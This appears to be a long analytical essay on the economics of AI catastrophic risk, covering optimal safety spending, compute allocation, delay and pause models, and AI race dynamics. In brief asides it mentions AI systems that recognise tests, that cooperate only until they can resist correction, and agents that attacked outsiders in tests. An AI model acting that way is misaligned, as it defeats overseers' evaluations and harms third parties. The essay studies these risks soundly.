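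The case for taking risks on behalf of poorer people also depends on how much of the growth they receive. Extinction would kill everyone, but most of the new income could go to those who own AI companies and data centres. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected rapid AI progress to concentrate wealth further. If consumption grew by only 2% a year for someone on half the average, their acceptable risk at γ = 2 would fall from 4% to 0.8%, about the same as for the person on twice the average.

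People of different ages and health could also reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want superintelligence early. If it would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left would gain years on average at any extinction risk below 67%. A person with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%.

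The people who decide may not resemble any of these groups. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones warns that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Based on careers and public statements, Growiec and Prettner say the same of political leaders and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence of anyone's preferences, but the consequences could be large. If AI brings 10% growth but does not lengthen lives, a founder with γ close to 1 would accept a 35% risk of extinction on behalf of a public that, at γ = 3, would accept 1.9%.

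## How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and calculates how much they should spend on reducing the danger.

Jones starts with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity in response. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

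A calculation based on the value of a statistical life also gives a large sum. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones spreads this amount over 10 to 20 years and gets 5–10% of income a year. But this is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it.

### The formula and the full model

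In Jones's model, people should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do them as much good as ordinary consumption. That gives:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and 1 − s is the share left for consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk, δ, falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. In this paper, the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so V is about 180 for a life valued at $10 million. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the formula gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

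The full model replaces the fixed η with a curve, because the first dollars should buy more safety than later ones:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending x removes that fraction. In the baseline, which gives no weight to future generations, people face a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

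| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
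| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

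These percentages look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 times annual GDP, or about $134,000 per person, and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the model. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, but people pay for safety over a ten-year period, so the value should be 18 such periods. The calculation instead treats ten years of reduced consumption as one year.

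The best spending in the baseline is zero when both are in the same units. It rises above zero only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, reaching 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at 10%. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is too high as well. The simple formula's 1.8% is a share of a single year's income. Spread over a decade, it is 0.18% a year, which is still about $56 billion a year in the US.

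### What a dollar of safety buys

The answer of zero spending at a 1% risk depends on a pessimistic guess about how well spending reduces the risk, so it is a weak argument for doing nothing. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $310 billion lowers the risk only from 1% to about 0.9965%. Jones chose that curve for illustration, and nobody has measured the actual effect of spending.

If we count only American lives and value each at $10 million, a $100 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points, because that reduction is worth $300 to each American. The first few billion dollars could easily lower the risk by much more than that. Some of the precautions that AISI adopted after its July incident, such as requiring a specific reason for internet access, cost very little. The case for spending tens of billions is therefore much stronger than the case for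 trillions.

The effectiveness of safety work is the least certain input. Surveys at least give a range for the risk, and governments have decades of data on what people pay for their own safety. Measuring effectiveness would require linking a known amount of safety work to a change in the danger. A developer could record the cost of a new training method and count how often its agents attack outsiders in simulated tests before and after adopting it. This would give a price for reducing one kind of bad behaviour, provided the agents did not recognise the tests. Forecasting panels could then estimate how much the improvement lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but that would still be a judgement. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also wants to know how much particular safety work reduces the assessed danger, and warns against counting publications or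 evaluation tasks instead.

### What companies spend now

The best public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company labelled the work as best it could. It also cautioned that the share does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports.

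Gan cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which reports compute and infrastructure costs of $5.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026. At least 73% of compute spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73% were research, 6% of it would be about $240 million a quarter, or roughly $1 billion a year, excluding salaries.

OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. If half of that went to research and 6% of the research to safety, OpenAI would spend another $1.5 billion on safety. The 6% figure comes from Anthropic and may not fit OpenAI. But even if the true total for the two companies were several times $2.5 billion, it would be far below 1% of US GDP.

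The 6% is also low compared with earlier targets. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had already secured to keeping superintelligence aligned over the next four years. In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

### Where the compute should come from

To get more compute for safety soon, a company has to take it from customers or from the research that makes models more capable. Gan compares these two options in a scenario where AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top human experts in 18 months. At full speed, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A regulator then allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received, about two months' worth.

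If customers give up compute at a constant rate, safety's share rises to 14.8% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. Spending the same budget early lowers that chance to 51%. In the best plan Gan found, safety's share of compute starts at more than a third and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Customers give up less when the spending comes early because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them, and what researchers learn early reduces every later danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

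Whether capability research should also give up compute depends partly on whether its chips can serve customers once the research finishes. If they can, slowing the research delays that benefit, and taking compute from customers now does less harm. If they can't, the delay harms customers much less, and research should give up some compute. It should also do so if it already uses more than about 64% of compute, because losing one percentage point then slows it less. Anthropic's 73% is above that level, but that figure includes compute for free users and internal work, so the research share could be lower.

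Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The fall from 75% to 51% is therefore not evidence that safety research works. The model is more informative about how to divide a given budget, because the productivity of safety research matters much less for that than for how much to spend, where it matters a great deal. In Gan's tests, not knowing this productivity raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points under the best fixed plan. Not knowing whether safety work also makes models more capable raises it by up to 5.9 points.

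Enforcing a shift of compute from capability research to safety would require records of how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload, and they think robust audits could limit the error to about 6%. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. An audit that accurate could probably confirm a change that large, but it might miss a small one.

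### The case without distant generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution, justifies spending far more on safety than governments do now. Some philosophers argue for such spending because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think that counting those lives in full would require governments to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept.

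"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" estimates the benefits of a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. It assumes the programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At only $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which $517 billion is the benefit to Americans already alive.

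Shulman and Thornley choose cautious values for most of these inputs. If the programme reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is worth $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. However, they defend the 0.1-point reduction only as a modest target that the programme could plausibly meet, so the estimate of effectiveness is again weakly supported.

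AI safety work can justify its cost with an even smaller reduction in risk, because it accounts for at most $10 billion of the total. On the cautious values, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the ten-year risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. The calculation uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century, which is roughly 1% a decade. At that level, safety work would need to remove less than one part in 600 of the risk. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, it would need to remove about a sixth.

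### Where cost-benefit analysis may fail

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the average expected loss may not be a usable measure of risk when extreme losses are hard to rule out. When people have to infer the size of a danger from limited data, the probability of extreme losses may shrink so slowly as the losses get larger that the expected loss has no upper limit.

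Suppose a disaster could cut consumption to a half of its current level, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and each outcome is half as likely as the one before. With risk aversion of 2, each halving of consumption roughly doubles the harm. Each outcome then adds about the same amount to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each outcome is only a quarter as likely as the one before, the total is finite.

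Weitzman's result also requires that harm have no limit. William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, among other economists, objected that a cap on harm makes the expected loss finite. Jones's models have such a cap for extinction, because death has a value of zero in them. In those models, an infinite loss could come only from people who survive in extreme poverty, which would absurdly make their survival worse than extinction. Weitzman's theorem therefore shows that how much is worth spending to prevent extinction can depend heavily on where an economist sets the cap, not that any price is worth paying. For extinction, the cap depends mostly on how much weight the economist gives to future generations.

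Spending on AI risk also competes with spending on other dangers. *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by Ian Martin and Pindyck, shows that a society can be right to leave one disaster unaddressed even though preventing it would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. In an invented example, two equal threats each cost 30% of consumption to prevent, and people would pay 40% to be rid of either one. With risk aversion of 2, the paper's formula implies that people would pay only 57% to be rid of both, while preventing both costs 51%. Preventing the second threat adds 21 percentage points of cost but only 17 of benefit, so the society should prevent only one.

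That problem is serious for programmes that cost a tenth of GDP, but it hardly affects the one Shulman and Thornley propose. Their programme would cost about 0.13% of US GDP a year, which would leave people almost as able to pay for the next project.

Some people would replace these calculations with a precautionary rule. The mild version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Jones's approach is compatible with that. A stricter version would forbid a potentially dangerous technology until its makers show that it is safe. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and colleagues defend a strict rule for threats of total ruin. They argue that a society that keeps accepting small chances of ruin will eventually be ruined, however large the gains along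 the way.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary rule forbids every option, because inaction has dangers too. Delaying AI, for example, could lead to the deaths of patients it would have helped to cure. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers this objection in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the rule to special cases. He argues that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable.

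Extinction meets the last condition, and the wide spread of expert estimates largely meets the first. People disagree most about the gains, which matter far more to the ill and the poor than to healthy people in rich countries. Even where all three conditions hold, the rule does not set a budget. It could justify blocking a launch, but a government choosing between $10 billion and $300 billion for safety research would still have to estimate what each sum would buy.

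## Whether waiting makes AI safer

Besides spending more on safety research, society could delay AI development to give researchers more time. Delay is most valuable when the harm would be irreversible and people are quickly learning whether it will happen.

Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of bringing an industry $10 billion over ten years and a 10% chance of causing $50 billion of permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth $4 billion on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a one-year study would show for certain whether the system is harmful, waiting is worth $8.1 billion on average, because the industry gives up only a tenth of the gain and avoids the damage. Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting. The advantage disappears if the industry would learn nothing from the study, or if it can withdraw the system cheaply. If withdrawal limited the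 damage to $5 billion, adopting at once would be worth $8.5 billion, which is more than waiting.

### Why adoption might be gradual

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that students learn less with them.

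In their main example, society starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming, and expects it to take 20 years on average if it is. Each quiet year is mildly good news. The belief falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

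Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. μ is the believed probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Damage is δ times the sector's output, and ρ is the discount rate. The least harmful sectors switch first, and others follow as μ falls and the new technology's output grows relative to the old one's, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

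A technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption. With a 4% discount rate, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, but almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. One reason is that the potential damage grows along with the technology. A permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up only a small part of them.

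Private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, the damage in a sector is four times the sector's output, and a firm there bears only half of that damage. The table applies the formula to this example, first as given and then with a slightly higher discount rate.

| Growth of the new technology | Years to full adoption: best for society, 4% discount rate | Firms' own choice, 4% discount rate | Best for society, 5% discount rate |
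|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 43 | 31 | 36 |
| 3.8% | 59 | 40 | 32 |

Firms finish adopting AI 12 to 19 years too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would have little reason to wait.

The surprising result depends on growth being close to the discount rate. The last column shows that at a 5% discount rate, the faster-growing technology should spread sooner. The model does not work when growth is above the discount rate, such as the 10% in Jones's examples. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth speeds up adoption when the damage is small enough that people would keep using the technology anyway. Their case that adoption should be gradual and that firms move too fast is stronger than their case for slowing down the most productive technologies.

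### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". His 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares it with learning by doing, where harms come to light only through use, so society learns little by waiting.

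Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also causes damage of 4 in each if it is harmful. Without learning, it is worth adopting only if the chance of harm, p, is below 25%. Now suppose a period of full use reveals any harm, and people can then withdraw the technology. The expected payoff is 1 − 4p in the first period and 1 − p in the second. The total, 2 − 5p, is positive if p is below 40%. Someone who puts p between 25% and 40% might therefore want to adopt AI quickly to find out whether it is harmful, even though they expect it to do more harm than good.

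If nobody can undo adoption, a partial trial may be best. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, society should start with two-thirds of the economy instead of all of it. If the chance of harm is 27%, it should start with about 45% instead of none.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. People can learn a lot about these harms from AI in use, since no laboratory test can show how students or social media users will adapt to a product over several years. Learning from use works much less well for loss of control, because people may not get a later chance to apply what they learned. Years of good behaviour would also be weak evidence of safety if a system cooperated only until it was strong enough to resist correction.

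People can still learn about the models already in use while a more capable one is delayed. Developers can also learn a good deal before release, as the tests at OpenAI and AISI in July 2026 showed, although those tests reached outsiders by mistake. Gans's argument is therefore stronger against withholding finished models from the public than against developing their successors more slowly.

### Danger that builds up during a delay

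Delay can also be dangerous. State risk builds up the longer society stays at a level of technology, like the risk of nuclear war while countries keep missiles ready to launch. Transition risk comes from advancing to a new level, for example by training a model with unknown properties. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth can lower total risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level.

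Suppose reaching a safe level of technology carries a 2% transition risk, and state risk is 1% a year until then. If reaching that level takes ten years, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × e^(−0.10), or about 11%. If it takes two years, the total is about 4%, because the transition risk is the same but there are eight fewer years of state risk.

This assumes that the danger ends when the new technology arrives. If the 1% yearly risk continues forever, the total risk over a century is about 64% at either speed. If the technology raises the yearly risk to 2%, faster arrival increases the total risk. After ten years, it is about 18% on the fast path and 11% on the slow one.

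Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the danger might fade because growth brings protective technologies sooner and because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, as in Jones's models. Risk could then rise at first and fall later, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve in the economics of inequality. In a 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

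Moving faster could also make the transition more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Suppose making the journey five times as fast also makes the transition five times as risky. The two-year journey then has a total risk of about 11%, the same as the ten-year one. The safest journey takes about four and a half years and has a total risk of about 9%.

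Their main result is about speeding up all technology together, including technology that makes people safer. An AI company that speeds up only its models' capabilities may leave less time for safety research. Faster AI reduces the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases only if it helps control them. The result is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one for speeding up AI in particular.

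### A speed limit that responds to news

A regulator who wants gradual development has to impose it on companies that know more about their technology than the regulator does and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study this problem when people learn both by using a technology and by waiting. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology by each date. A company that stays within the cap pays nothing.

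For example, a regulator might limit a new model to 1 million users in its first year. If tests and early use go well, the cap rises to 10 million, and if they go badly, it stays at 1 million. A company that privately discovers a problem can stop at 100,000. The regulator sets the caps by working out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.

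The speed limit has the best worst-case guarantee in a particular sense. The regulator does not know what the company will learn, or how much of the gain and harm it will take into account. For any policy, including a tax, some combination of these unknowns gives society the worst average result. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case than the speed limit. The proof has two main steps:

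1. The company may know nothing that the regulator does not. In that case, no policy can beat the regulator's own plan.
2. The speed limit never does worse than that plan. The company is at least as willing to take risks as society, so if it goes slower than the cap, it has a reason for caution that society would share.

They also show that, among policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would never later have reason to replace it with a clearly better policy.

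The guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the company, but not if the regulator is mistaken about the technology. If the regulator wrongly believes that a disaster is very unlikely, it will set the caps too high. A disaster could also happen while every company obeys the caps. Another policy might do better on average, so the proof matters most to a regulator with little idea of what companies know or want. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out rivals that do not wait.

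### People who die during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might save many of them. Bostrom therefore asks how long people alive today should want to wait before launching one if safety work steadily lowers the risk of doing so. The table gives some of his answers, assuming that people want to maximize their life expectancy and do not discount the future.

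| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The falls are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18% after a year. Waits are short when safety work is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. They are often short when safety work is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. Discounting can change the answer. With a 3% discount rate, people who face a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years instead of launching now.

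Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system powerful enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for a year, and much more slowly after that. If such a system is five years away and the risk today is 20%, the best pause after building it is about nine months. Bostrom therefore advises building the system quickly and then pausing before launch, or being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for hurrying through the earlier stage depends on these assumed rates.

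Safety tests can justify either a longer or a shorter wait before launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15% to 17%, because people gain more from launching earlier when the tests look good. The tests help only if a dangerous system doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

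The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To give people 40 more years on average, it sets their death rate at 2.5% a year. But the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.8% of the world's population, because most people now alive will die decades from now. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using 0.8% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it would still be several years.

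Most replies have been about whose interests count. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today", a sharp change from Bostrom's earlier work on future generations. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in the comments that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka argued there that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality.

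Bostrom answers that the paper deliberately examines one moral view, which might be part of a more plausible mixture of views. People care about their parents as well as their children, and governments already give much less weight to distant generations than to current citizens. Those are fair reasons to count the deaths that a delay allows, but not to ignore future people.

Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a more useful one later. Developers might move their work into secret or military programmes. If chips continued to improve during the pause, progress could jump once it ended.

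### Whether a month of delay is worth its cost

In all these models, whether to wait another month depends on whether the delay prevents more harm than it causes. That depends on which harms are counted. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction would ignore ordinary deaths and count the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is just under 1%.

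In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the same test to a pause in developing more capable models. A pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but the models already in use still carry state risk. Suppose future models carry a total risk of 20%, and a month of research would cut that by 0.4 percentage points. A one-month pause then lowers the overall risk if existing models carry a 0.1% risk a month, but raises it if they carry 0.5%. A pause achieves much less if nobody uses the time for safety research, or if what researchers learn doesn't apply to later models.

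The answer again depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's main scenario, a company that devotes all its compute to safety takes 2.9 months to halve the danger. At that rate, bringing the most advanced model's risk down to about 1% a month would take at least 17 months, or at least 34 if research were half as productive. Gan again fitted the productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgements, so these figures illustrate how sensitive the answer is to that assumption and should not be read as estimates of how long a pause should last.

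## Why companies may race despite the danger

A company that thinks a pause is worthwhile may still refuse to pause alone. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it might be good for AI to advance slightly more slowly than he was predicting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too. When asked on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports these remarks, along with Amodei's view that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which everyone slows down.

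Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September, AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race that they could not safely slow on their own. People who say this may be sincere, because companies may all prefer a slower race while each has good reason not to slow down. But a company that wanted to race could easily say the same thing.

### A private prize and a shared disaster

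The first company to build a much more capable system may keep a large part of the gain, but if the system causes a disaster, everyone suffers, including rivals that were more careful. Because of this externality, a company cannot protect itself from a rival's mistake by slowing down.

Suppose two companies could each build such a system. The first to succeed gains 1, each loses 9 if there is a disaster, and the chance of disaster is p whoever wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

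- If p is below about 5%, both would rather race than stop together.
- Between 5% and 10%, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if both stopped, but each gains by going ahead whatever the other does.
- Above 10%, each would stop if it were sure the other would stop too, but would still race against a rival that raced.

If a company's rival is racing, the danger doesn't deter the company from racing too, because its expected loss is 9p either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the loss cancels out in the same way in a model of when to deploy AI.

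Above 10%, the companies mainly need assurance about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need some way to punish cheating. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma at all, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.)

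These cutoffs depend on how bad a disaster would be for the people who decide. A company worth $500 billion that could gain $4.5 trillion can lose only a ninth of what it might gain. If its managers counted only that money, they would prefer racing to a joint pause at any risk below about 82%. Executives who sincerely want a joint pause must therefore either think the risk is very high or care about more than the company's value, such as their own lives and other people's.

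### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the starting point for most later models of AI races. In its model, several teams differ in capability, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. The winner gets 1 if all goes well, the losers get 1 − e, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. The number e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

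If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's lead, Δ, limits how high it can set its safety level, s, in proportion to the lead's size. A runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected utility is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses no more safety than that. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

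A close race between bitter rivals is therefore the most dangerous kind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study companies that promise to share any extremely large profits they make. Such a promise should have much the same effect as reducing enmity between the rivals, because it makes winning less valuable compared with losing.

Surprisingly, Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that does not know its position in the race has less reason to expect that a small cut in safety will decide the outcome. But the teams in this model choose their level of safety only once, so the model cannot show whether a company would slow down after seeing a rival do so.

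### Why the number of companies matters

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of competing firms affects safety. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes its system less likely to cause a disaster. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more to speed and less to safety, because a firm with rivals gains from speed not only by reaching AGI sooner but also by beating them to it.

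Beyond a critical number of firms, the race becomes so dangerous that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms keep racing. In an invented example, the winner gains 10 if AGI succeeds, every firm loses 40 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 30%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if four rivals are racing, a firm that drops out still expects to lose 0.3 × 40 = 12, while one that stays in with a one-in-five chance of winning expects to lose only 10.6. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

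Competitive pressure also gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation. A rule that slows every competitor reduces the pressure to cut back on safety, so a company can sincerely support such a rule and still race as hard as it can while none exists.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also lowers the chance that AGI causes a disaster, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed. With more firms than that, extra resources raise the chance of disaster. A likely explanation is that these firms are racing only because others are, so they spend most of the extra money on going faster.

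A limit on chips could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded race and increase it in a race between a few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the remaining ones. This is hard to do because nobody knows the critical number. It depends on how much companies value winning and fear disaster, both of which are hard to measure.

The model also implies an unusual argument for mergers. If two frontier developers merge and keep the same total resources, the industry should shift some spending from speed to safety. Competition authorities would normally object that a merger raises prices and weakens the incentive to innovate. A merger would also give fewer people control over a powerful technology, and even a monopolist would ignore much of the harm to the public.

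A public project could help by putting safety first, which would also give private companies less reason to hurry. But rivals would have to believe it would stay cautious. If a government built it mainly to beat another country, it would add another competitor. A company's promise to move slowly must also be believable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment leads rivals to slow down too, but a promise the company can drop when it falls behind would do little to slow them.

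In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of moving first can lead competing firms to deploy AI too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long because they want to learn from a rival's experience. Such waiting, like Gans's learning by doing, helps with reversible harms but not with extinction.

### Where a race would stop

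*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe and respond to each other. Each firm improves its technology until it decides to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology and falls to zero once both firms have stopped, so the model concerns transition risk.

In a simple version, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α = 0.5 a year, while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of β = 0.25. If the firms can observe each other perfectly, they stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.5 a year, because the danger then cancels the gain from continuing. Stopping at 0.25 would be more profitable for both, since joint progress raises each firm's profits at a rate of only α − β = 0.25. If the hazard rate doubles each year, going from 0.25 to 0.5 takes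 one more year and carries a 30% chance of disaster.

Neither firm continues past a hazard of 0.5, because each can stop first and rely on its rival to want to stop too. In this version, a monopolist would also stop at 0.5, which weakens the argument for mergers.

Stopping first is less attractive if the rival takes time to notice, because until then the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing forever can become an equilibrium, in which neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone and disaster is certain.

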